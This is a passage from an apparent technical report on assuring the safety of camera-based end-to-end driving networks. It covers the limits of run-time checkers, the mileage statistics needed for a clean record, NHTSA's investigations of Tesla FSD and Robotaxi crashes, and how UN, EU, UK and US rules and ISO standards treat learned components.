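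These run-time monitors miss too many failures for a driverless car to rely on them alone. In the comparison by Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle missed 21% of failures, and even the ensembles missed 6%. Those failures came from simulated bad weather and deliberately faulty networks, so the rates may not apply to failures caused by the loss of a single cue.

A missing cue may also be hard to detect because the cue can occupy little of the image. Suppose a distant lane line covers 100 of 10,000 pixels and differs from the asphalt by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the line changes the image by an average of 0.003 per pixel. A passing cloud that darkens every pixel by 0.05 changes the image more than 16 times as much. A detector that measures overall difference could not flag the missing line without also flagging the harmless cloud.

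Familiar-looking scenes can also be dangerous. At roadworks, an outdated lane line looks normal, and a network may follow it with high confidence.

### When the checker shares the network's cue

A checker is most useful if it fails at different times from the network it checks. Suppose the network steers wrongly on 1 in 1,000 stretches of road, and the checker misses 1 in 100 wrong commands. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 100,000 stretches. Now suppose misleading lane paint causes half of the network's errors and always misleads the checker too, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Both then fail on about 1 in 2,000 stretches, roughly 50 times as often.

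Kalaria and colleagues' design is open to this problem. The barrier needs the car's position in the lane, which a second network estimates from the same camera images that the driving network receives. Both networks learned from recordings of the same track. The group's heat maps highlighted the track markings for steering and speed, and the position network may well depend on those markings too.

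If old markings lay half a metre to the right of the real lane, the driving network might follow them while the position network estimated that the car was centred. The barrier would then calculate a full margin on both sides and leave the steering command unchanged. The uncertainty estimate might not help, because the markings would resemble those in the training data. The design also gives more weight to the driving network's command when that network's uncertainty is low and the position estimate's is high. Glare or dirt on the lens could also affect both networks, and defect investigators have examined camera degradation that went undetected in cars on the road.

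Zhou, Liu and colleagues connect the checker and the network even more closely in *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. Their safety controller adjusts the planned path using equations of motion and a penalty for approaching obstacles. This can correct a path that passes too close to a detected car. But the path and the list of obstacles come from the same network, which uses three cameras and lidar. If the network misses a pedestrian, the controller applies no penalty for approaching that pedestrian.

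A steering limit avoids this weakness because it depends on the command, not the image, but it can't distinguish a wrong command from a right one. A checker that uses a stored map and satellite positioning could distinguish them without lane paint, but it would fail where the map was out of date or the signal was poor. Lidar could locate a kerb in darkness, but snow might hide it from both lidar and camera.

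Using different sensors or networks is not enough to establish that the checker fails independently of the driving network. A tester can measure independence by moving or erasing one cue at a time and recording whether both fail together. Inserting random wrong commands is easier, but it can overstate how well the checker works. If the checker misses 1% of random errors and 40% of the network's own errors, the 40% rate is the relevant one on the road because the checker must catch the network's own errors there.

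## Mileage, crashes and defect investigations

Driving on real roads tests the network and its checker together, including when the same cue misleads both. Crashes can be counted without knowing which cue failed. If a car drives far enough without a fatal crash, knowing which cues it steers by may seem unnecessary.

### How many miles a clean record needs

Let R be the highest failure rate an assessor would accept, expressed as the probability of a failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent, a car with that rate has a probability of (1 − R)ⁿ of driving n miles without a failure. For small R this is almost exactly e^(−Rn). A clean record is convincing if such a car would probably not have achieved it, so the assessor sets

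e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

where C is the confidence level. Taking logarithms gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

For 95% confidence, the car has to drive about three times the average distance between failures at the benchmark rate without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the car has to cover 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars averaging 25 mph 12.5 years of nonstop driving. The 95% means that a car with a higher death rate than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, not that the car is 95% likely to be safe.

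A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the car is better than human drivers, not just as good, takes far more miles. The last row of the table gives the mileage at which a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20%.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
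| Failure-free miles to show the car is no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that estimates in the billions of miles use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters for a fleet with only a few deaths, but it has little effect on the 11-billion-mile figure, because a car that was 20% better would still cause about 99 deaths over that distance.

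Testing injury and crash rates takes far fewer miles than testing death rates, but a good injury record is weak evidence about deaths. Suppose a shortcut kills one person every 50 million miles, nearly twice the human rate, and causes no lesser injuries. In 3.9 million miles, it would have only a 7.5% chance of causing a death. The benchmark for crashes is less certain. The official human rate is 190 crashes per 100 million miles, but drivers don't report many minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true rate is 382. If a developer recorded every crash, however minor, and compared the total with the official rate, a car that drove as well as a human would appear to crash twice as often.

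### What earlier evidence adds

Developers usually have some evidence about a car before it goes on the road, which Bayesian inference can use and the zero-failure formula ignores. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as the miles accumulate. When there are few failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can seldom justify a whole distribution.

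Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for much less: a target failure rate ε, and the probability θ that the car already meets it. Many priors fit those two numbers. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence. If there are no failures, the least favourable prior has probability θ that the rate is exactly ε and probability 1 − θ that it is just above the benchmark R. Clean miles count against the higher rate more than the lower one, and the required distance is

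n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (R − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the target at a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, while an assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

It is hard to justify 90% confidence in this before any road testing when the network's cues are unknown. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simulation, or from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. If a cue experiment showed that this subsystem relied on the same lane paint as the network, the assessor would have to lower the confidence, θ. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the required mileage from 69 million to 273 million, almost the same as without any prior evidence.

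### Carrying mileage to new roads and new versions

Both formulas treat the failure rate as constant from mile to mile. If the network relies on a shortcut, the rate depends on whether the misleading conditions are present, so failures may cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for clustering with a separate probability that one failure follows another. But the overall failure rate also changes if the misleading conditions become more common.

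Suppose a network steers by lane paint and causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles where the paint is good and 20 where it is worn. In a region where 1% of the miles have worn paint, the average is

0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.4

In a region where 20% of the miles have worn paint, the death rate is about 4.2. The same network's death rate has risen from less than half the human benchmark to nearly four times it.

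An assessor who knew that a network relied on lane paint could survey a new region's roads, find the paint worn, and refuse to carry the mileage over. If experiments had shown that the network steers just as well by the road edge, and the new roads had clear edges, the worn paint would be no reason to discard the old record. An assessor who doesn't know the cue doesn't know whether to survey paint, kerbs, or something else. The same problem arises with seasons, since a summer record contains little snow. Even a change of weather can matter, as PilotNet's trouble in Las Vegas showed.

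When the network's cue is known, it is easier to rule out applying one region's mileage record to another than to justify it. If the fleet in the first region had driven 275 million miles without a death, only 2.75 million of those would have been on worn paint. For those miles, the zero-failure formula gives only an upper bound on the death rate on worn paint of about 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human benchmark.

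Mileage is harder to use as evidence after a software update, because retraining can change the network's cues, and even a new random seed can change how it drives. Strictly, each retrained version starts again at zero miles. Zhao and colleagues point out that a redesign prompted by a fatal crash may also make earlier data obsolete. They suggest that old mileage could still count if the car's overall reliability depends mainly on a safety subsystem that isn't updated. But a new network may make different mistakes, which the subsystem may be worse at catching.

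If cue experiments show that the old and new networks respond alike when the tester moves, erases and combines the listed cues, it is more plausible that their failure rates are similar. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old version is as safe as a human driver, and 80% sure from the experiments that the new version is no worse than the old. The probability that both are true is at least 0.95 + 0.80 − 1, or 75%. That is a useful starting point, but it is well below 95%, and the 80% is a judgement that an unlisted cue could overturn.

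Developers also track disengagements, which occur when a human takes over from the system. Zhao and colleagues fitted trend models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data to forecast future rates, but they warn against treating a falling rate as proof of safety. As a system improves, its human supervisor may trust it more and intervene less readily when it fails.

### Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

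Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began a preliminary evaluation of it in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed that evaluation with a notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, and opened an engineering analysis, which is a more detailed investigation but not a finding that the cars are defective. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in mid-October, described the investigation as still at that stage.

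The second NHTSA notice covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage. It lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents. The alleged defect is in the software that should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

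These are the best official records of a camera-only system failing on public roads, but they provide little evidence about steering cues, because missing a vehicle ahead is mainly a failure to brake, and glare and dust, like fog, hide several cues at once. The crashes are better evidence of common-cause failure, since the driving software and the system meant to detect degraded camera input apparently failed under the same conditions.

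Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so nobody outside the company could separate the miles the fleet drove before the update from those it drove after. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

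In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), with a reply due on 12 August. It asked how many fog, glare and dust scenes the detector's training and test data contain, and how often the detector raises false alarms or misses real problems. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Finally, NHTSA asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

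NHTSA also wants monthly mileage for each driving mode, but not for each kind of visibility, so even a complete answer would not give the crash rate in fog or glare. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not establish that this rate is low, because the relevant denominator is the number of miles that FSD drove while its cameras' view was impaired.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. It covers 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The public accounts again do not show whether the system missed the light, misread it or followed some other cue.

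### Crash reports from driverless cars

Software drives the cars in Tesla's Robotaxi service, though a safety monitor rides along on some trips. The service uses ordinary Model Y cars and the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA's file of driverless incidents contained 43 Robotaxi reports at the latest count, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. AutoGuide used AI to write the article, but UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, citing the news site Electrek, gives the same total. The median speed before impact was 1 mph and the highest 29 mph.

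Many of these incidents provide no evidence about the steering network. One Cybercab was stationary when a reversing car hit it, and a pickup truck ran into the back of another. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that at least five Robotaxi collisions happened after a remote operator had taken control. Two other Cybercab incidents are more relevant. One car drove into a large pothole full of water, and another drove over a raised concrete edge, across a pavement and down a kerb. In both places the ground may have looked flat in a single image. The reports don't show whether the network uses visual motion or any other cue to height, so that would be worth testing.

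Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. With no failures, the confidence that the injury rate is below the human benchmark of 77 per 100 million miles is

C = 1 − e^(−Rn) = 1 − e^(−2.4) ≈ 91%

This result is promising, but a single case could change it. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* quotes an NHTSA report from Dallas in September, in which a Model Y in driverless mode hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a rider claimed to have sought medical care. If that counts as an injury and the trip belongs in Tesla's total, the confidence falls to 69%. The trip may not belong there, because Tesla's figure excludes trips with a safety monitor and it is unclear from the quoted summary whether one was aboard.

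The figure also excludes Cybercab test cars with steering wheels and human drivers. Those cars had four crashes in September, including two with minor injuries and one at 53 mph. The human benchmark covers every kind of road in the country, while the driverless cars mostly drive on slow streets in a few cities. A fairer comparison would use human drivers on the same streets at the same times. Serious injuries may be rare at such low speeds whoever is driving, and a clean record there is little evidence of safety on motorways.

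### Disputes about mileage and comparison groups

Miles are no longer scarce for supervised driving, but a large total doesn't show that the system can handle every rare situation safely. NHTSA's letter quotes a Tesla post claiming that the company's global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which would be 275 million miles in about 32 hours. The post concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". However, the fleet's total includes manual driving, and when FSD is on, the record reflects the combined performance of the system and its driver. Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in fog, its crash rate will look good partly because humans did the driving in harder conditions.

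*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, also disputes the company's comparisons. It notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Over January to September, Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which airbags deployed rose by 186% off highways, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. The shift away from highways can explain little of this increase, because it would raise the average crash rate by only about 7% even if city miles were three times as dangerous as highway miles. Growth in total mileage could explain far more, so the newsletter's argument depends on Tesla's own mileage figures.

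The mileage an automated car needs also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark includes motorcycles, which have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles. Leaving them out would lower the human death rate and so raise the required mileage. The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Using the blog's figures, this correction adds about 9% to the mileage. The objection is fair, but it matters much less than whether the automated cars and the human drivers use similar roads.

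### What a crash investigation can recover

Investigators first have to establish whether the driver or the software was in control, which is often possible. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Tesla's Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. In the October crash covered by Digital Trends, the driver of a car that hit a parked police vehicle in California said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not yet confirmed this from the car's logs.

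Public crash records seldom show more than whether driver assistance was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data confirmed that it was on, but the public version was redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same problem with federal records of other deaths. A car that crosses a median may have followed a misleading line, lost the road edge in glare, or responded to its driver's hand on the wheel, and a record that the system was "engaged" does not show which of these happened.

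NHTSA can demand much more information than it publishes. For each crash in poor visibility, it asked Tesla for the software version, the alerts, the video, the logs and an image of the system's planned path. The first three rows of the table are based on that request, and the last row shows what a cue experiment would add.

| Recorded data | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Event data recorder and logs of messages between the car's computers | Was the driver or the system steering and braking? |
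| Camera video | Which cues were visible, and were any of them misleading? |
| Planned path and detected road users | Did the system miss the hazard, or detect it and plan badly? |
| Every input the network received, its internal memory and the exact trained network | Which cue changed the steering? |

With the data in the last row, an investigator could replay the moments before the crash. They would first check that the network produces the same steering as it did on the road, then test a suspected cue by erasing it from the images. Suppose a car followed an old lane line into a barrier at roadworks. If erasing the old line brings the planned path back into the correct lane, and erasing an equal area of plain asphalt does not, the line was probably responsible. NHTSA asked Tesla one such what-if question for each crash, which was whether a newer way of processing the camera signal would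 have improved detection and the system's response. It did not ask for the trained network or for replays with individual cues removed.

Ordinary crash video may not be good enough to replay through the network to find the cues it used. Compression can remove faint details, and some PilotNet networks steered by pixel-level traces that people could not see. A missing side camera or a few dropped frames would also alter disparity or visual motion. The manufacturer has to keep the exact version of the network that was driving, because a replay on an updated network would reveal the updated network's cues instead.

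## What regulations, standards and one recent approval required

An investigator can replay a crash only if the manufacturer has kept the network and its inputs, and someone must measure which cues the network relies on before an assessor can judge that reliance ahead of sale. Manufacturers may keep these records and take these measurements voluntarily, but regulators could also make them a condition of sale. In Europe and Japan, regulators could most naturally do this at type approval, when an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards, when it suspects a defect.

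### UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for two sets of rules with a shared technical core. UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that it is a template, and each country decides separately whether to write it into law. Both exclude driver assistance and cover systems that do all the driving within their ODD, including those that let the driver look away but may later hand back control.

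Regulation No. 185 should come into force around 30 January 2027. The vote on the draft only started a treaty procedure. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation is adopted and comes into force six months later unless more than a fifth of them object in that time. The UK Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) also gives early 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month after the vote, which is wrong for Regulation No. 185.

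The global regulation has no comparable date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a vote by WP.29 establishes such a regulation, and each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of it. A country that finds it can't do so gives its reasons in writing. According to session reports in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN documents on vehicle rules, China is already preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

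Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. The manufacturer must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, show that the test methods are credible, and present a safety case. After sale, it must monitor the cars and report significant safety events. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

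The clauses on the required level of safety describe how the car should behave. Regulation No. 185, as quoted by the Department for Transport, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The January 2026 draft of the global regulation sets nearly the same standard in section 3.1. Section 4.1.2.1 adds that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions", and section 4.1.2.6 that the system "shall comply with traffic rules". A US trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), quotes these sections in a letter to NHTSA. The experts changed the draft further before the vote, including its provisions on fallback and data recording.

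None of these clauses requires the manufacturer to show which cues the network uses. A network that steers by lane paint and one that follows the car ahead could both satisfy them if the car behaves well in the conditions tested.

A manufacturer's safety case could still include evidence about which cues the network uses. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car keeps to its lane on roads with worn paint, citing 10,000 km of simulated driving on such roads. An authority could object that every simulated road had a clean kerb and that the network may have been steering by it. The manufacturer could respond by testing whether the network relies on the kerb or by simulating more roads, and the rules largely let it choose which argument to make.

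According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an automated driving system can't rely on self-modifying, real-time learning. The network on the road is therefore the one the manufacturer tested, at least until the next software update. This restriction helps anyone testing which cues the network uses, because the results would be out of date if the car retrained itself after the test.

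### The competent and careful driver

The guidance accompanying the rules gives manufacturers a lot of freedom in applying the human standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text that describes the standard as a general concept and a technology-neutral basis for comparison. Under that text, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, and no single approach is presumed better than another.

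The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses similar words. It requires the government to aim for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers, and the Department for Transport proposes the "equivalent" level. The Department argues that this is already a higher standard than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. In workshops, members of the public often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and they tended to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours, with little reference to statistics or outcomes.

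A good test drive is weaker evidence about a network than about a person. Driving examiners can judge people well by their behaviour, without knowing whether they steer by the paint or by the kerb, because human drivers have similar eyes and years of experience of moving through the world. Someone who drives well in sunshine will probably still recognise a road when snow covers the lines, whereas a network may depend on something that disappears in snow. British officials are nonetheless building on the comparison with human drivers. The agency that runs driving tests has worked with the type-approval authority on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles.

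The department also cites research by Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel. The department notes that this result comes from one operator and may not hold for others. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the result is of little use for judging a car that steers by cameras alone.

### Simulation and monitoring requirements

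The requirement for a credible simulator is probably the part of the UN rules that an authority could most easily use to demand evidence of which cues the network uses, because the simulator has to reproduce those cues. But a manufacturer could also argue that its simulator is credible by comparing real and simulated images, or the paths of real and simulated cars, without testing any cue.

The draft rules are detailed in other respects. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that section 5.2.1 extends in some cases to the qualifications of individual staff who work with the simulation tools. It also complains that the draft sets no benchmark for sufficient validation. The second complaint matters more when the network's cues are unknown, because testers can't tell whether they have varied enough of the cues that matter.

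Monitoring after sale can catch problems that the tests missed, if the manufacturer measures the right things. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research on safety performance indicators that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary driving. The gap to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where guessing would score 0.5.

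Indicators like these could reveal that a fleet is having near misses before many people are hurt, but they would miss some steering faults. On an empty road, a car could follow an outdated lane line into a barrier, and an indicator based on the gap to the vehicle ahead would give no warning. Distance from the lane boundary would be a better indicator, but only if the system that measures it does not mistake the same line for the boundary. To connect near misses with a cue, the manufacturer would also have to record the state of the paint, the road edge and the visibility each time.

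### Steering and driver assistance in Europe

UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering equipment, including lane-keeping systems. An active lane-keeping system must prevent the car from crossing a lane marking, up to a sideways acceleration that the manufacturer specifies. For a passenger car, this can be no more than 3 m/s². The system may change the sideways acceleration by no more than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. Because the lane-marking rule is about where the car goes, a network that kept the car from crossing the marking by following the kerb would comply as well as one that followed the paint.

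These limits are too loose for a driver to correct every error in time. If a wrong command increased lateral acceleration at 5 m/s³ to the full 3 m/s², a centred car with 0.8 m to spare would reach the line after about one second, before most drivers could react. A much lower limit would prevent the system from steering through ordinary bends, so the regulation relies on such errors being rare.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, such as lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and automated lane changes (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The driver remains responsible, and the system must monitor whether the driver is still engaged, so the manufacturer can count the driver as part of its safety evidence.

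The EU has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026. The manufacturer's documentation must show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Like the UN rules, the regulation sets a standard for the result, and a manufacturer can try to meet it with any convincing mix of analysis and tests.

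The transparency duty in the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output. But the duty doesn't apply directly to vehicles under type-approval law; the Commission only has to take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Even if the duty did apply directly, it might not produce evidence of which cues the network uses, since a display of detected cars and lane lines could help a user interpret the output without showing what caused the steering.

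### The United States

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The global regulation could become the basis for one, but it fits American law badly because federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a car complies.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported the vote at WP.29 but objected to much of the draft. It argues that nobody can currently quantify a competent and careful driver, and that an absolute ban on causing collisions does not allow for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking. It also objects that requiring a safety case and a safety management system regulates a company's internal processes, while federal standards traditionally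 regulate the vehicle. It would prefer measurable performance criteria for particular scenarios.

In one respect, a cue test would suit the American model better than a comparison with a careful driver, because two laboratories with the same network and the same images should get the same answer. A rule could require the planned path to move by no more than 0.1 m when a tester moves the lane lines in an image by 0.3 m and leaves a clearly visible road edge in place. The limit would be difficult to choose, because the network ought to follow the lane lines on a wide road with no visible edge, and a regulator would need evidence that the chosen limit prevents crashes.

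Getting access to the trained network would be another obstacle. The alliance already sees risks to confidential business information in the documents the draft requires, and the network is more sensitive than most documents. Instead of taking a copy, an assessor could send edited images to the manufacturer and watch it run them through the network, but the assessor would need some assurance that the network tested was the one in the cars.

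NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket for comments on 31 July 2026, due to close a year later, and plans to release draft chapters one at a time. The 15 possible chapters that GlobalAutoRegs lists include safety cases, testing methods, roadworks and data recording. None has learned models or explanation in its title, although the chapters on safety cases and testing could cover them. The agency also has defect powers over cars already on the road, which it is using to investigate FSD in poor visibility.

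### What the technical standards require of learned components

Regulations usually leave engineering methods to technical standards, which a manufacturer can cite in its safety case. The UN group on AI in vehicles has collected the main standards in a reference list that GlobalAutoRegs describes.

ISO 26262, the oldest of these standards, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. They then trace requirements from the hazard down to individual hardware and software components. This works well for a failed sensor or a programming error. But a network that follows an outdated lane line hasn't malfunctioned, because the computer has stored every weight correctly and made no mistake in its calculations.

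ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards caused by inadequate performance or specification rather than by faults. Its central idea is the triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to make the known hazards acceptably rare and to discover unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

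A shortcut fits this description closely. If a network relies on painted lines, that reliance is the inadequacy, and an old line left at roadworks is the triggering condition. A manufacturer can look for triggering conditions without knowing the cue, either by driving long distances or by running a search program in simulation. But knowing the cue would make the search much shorter. For a network that steers by painted lines, engineers could test snow, roadworks and seams in the asphalt first.

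ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is more specific about AI. It covers safety requirements for a trained model, how its data are chosen and checked, testing, the safety argument and monitoring in use. It treats explainability as one of several properties that can support the argument. A manufacturer can therefore use methods for explaining the model, but it can also build its argument on robustness tests and well-chosen data.

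ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system, of which the network is only one part. UL 4600, an American standard, lists topics that a safety case has to address, including machine learning, but doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for driving. The lists make it harder to overlook a topic, and an independent assessor checks the result. How much a manufacturer has to find out about the network's cues would depend on that assessor's judgement.

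According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Lars Ullrich and colleagues argue that traditional automotive standards can't address the black-box nature of machine learning, which makes it hard for regulators to verify performance or predict failures. The criticism is fair for ISO 26262 but less so for ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, which let engineers record a shortcut as a hazard, but only if they have found it.

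### Proposals aimed at black-box systems

The UN's working group on AI in vehicles is compiling a catalogue of risks. The April 2026 version lists 23 across five stages, from specifying the system to monitoring it in use. One of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs, is black-box behaviour. Others are insufficient test coverage and distribution shift, where conditions on the road differ from those in the training data. A shortcut can involve all three. If the catalogue treats them separately, a manufacturer may address each with separate evidence, such as a heat map for black-box behaviour and a larger test set for insufficient coverage, without connecting them.

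For each risk, the catalogue cites standards and frameworks that suggest ways to manage it. The UK proposed six more risks, all organisational, including a lack of independence between a system's developers and the people who verify it. Independence matters in cue experiments because the tester chooses which cues to test. A developer who believes that the network follows the road edge may not think to test whether it follows banners.

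The catalogue is part of a reference document and isn't binding. The draft notes that current regulations may need evaluation to see whether they meet the testing and updating needs of AI.

Japan made a proposal specifically about end-to-end models on 2 October 2026. It acknowledged their advantages, such as flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. But it was concerned that people can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, that the model's behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group would identify the issues, discuss them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then consider amendments. The proposal contains no requirements yet, but it implies that the adopted rules have none written for these systems.

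Reproducibility is the easiest of Japan's concerns to address. A network with fixed weights gives nearly the same output whenever it receives the same inputs, unless it uses random numbers, and the car can record those too. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each taking 30 frames a second, with 1.2 million pixels per frame and one byte per pixel. The last 30 seconds before a crash would fill about 9 gigabytes without compression, which is a practical amount to store. The UN rules already require a data storage system for safety-relevant data, so Japan could propose adding the network's complete inputs and internal memory for those seconds, which would let investigators reproduce the decision.

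The Netherlands has proposed to regulate AI mainly through management processes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, its presentation of 22 October 2026 describes an AI management system that would work alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring on the road. The stated advantages include avoiding product-specific AI tests and not needing a new approval for every model update.

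There are good reasons for this approach. Manufacturers update their software often, and repeating the full approval each time would delay every update, including safety fixes. A fixed test is also easy to train for. If an authority used the same 500 edited images every year, a developer could add similar ones to the training data, and the network might pass without becoming more reliable on other roads.

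A well-run development process does not determine which cues a network learns. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random seed, and the two had different driving faults. An auditor who examined the process would have found no difference between them. A management system could address this by requiring the developer to repeat a set of cue experiments on every retrained version and keep the results for the authority. Without such a requirement, retraining could change the network's cues without the manufacturer or anyone else noticing.

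Another paper, from the UK and its type-approval authority, considers approving an automated driving system separately from the car that carries it. Separate approval could spare a supplier from repeating the assessment for every vehicle type. But it would also separate the network from its cameras, and a change in the cameras' calibration or spacing can disrupt the steering. The paper suggests that validation could still take place in the vehicle, which seems essential for camera-based steering.

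All of these ideas could enter the rules through amendments. The drafting group has sought authority to amend both regulations, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that it foresees at least two rounds of amendments. The group also has existing gaps to fix, as the UK pointed out in September that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements that no assessment provision covers. A new requirement on cues would therefore need its own assessment method to have much effect.

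### The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. Because a driver has to supervise the system, it counts as driver assistance and Regulation No. 185 doesn't apply to it.

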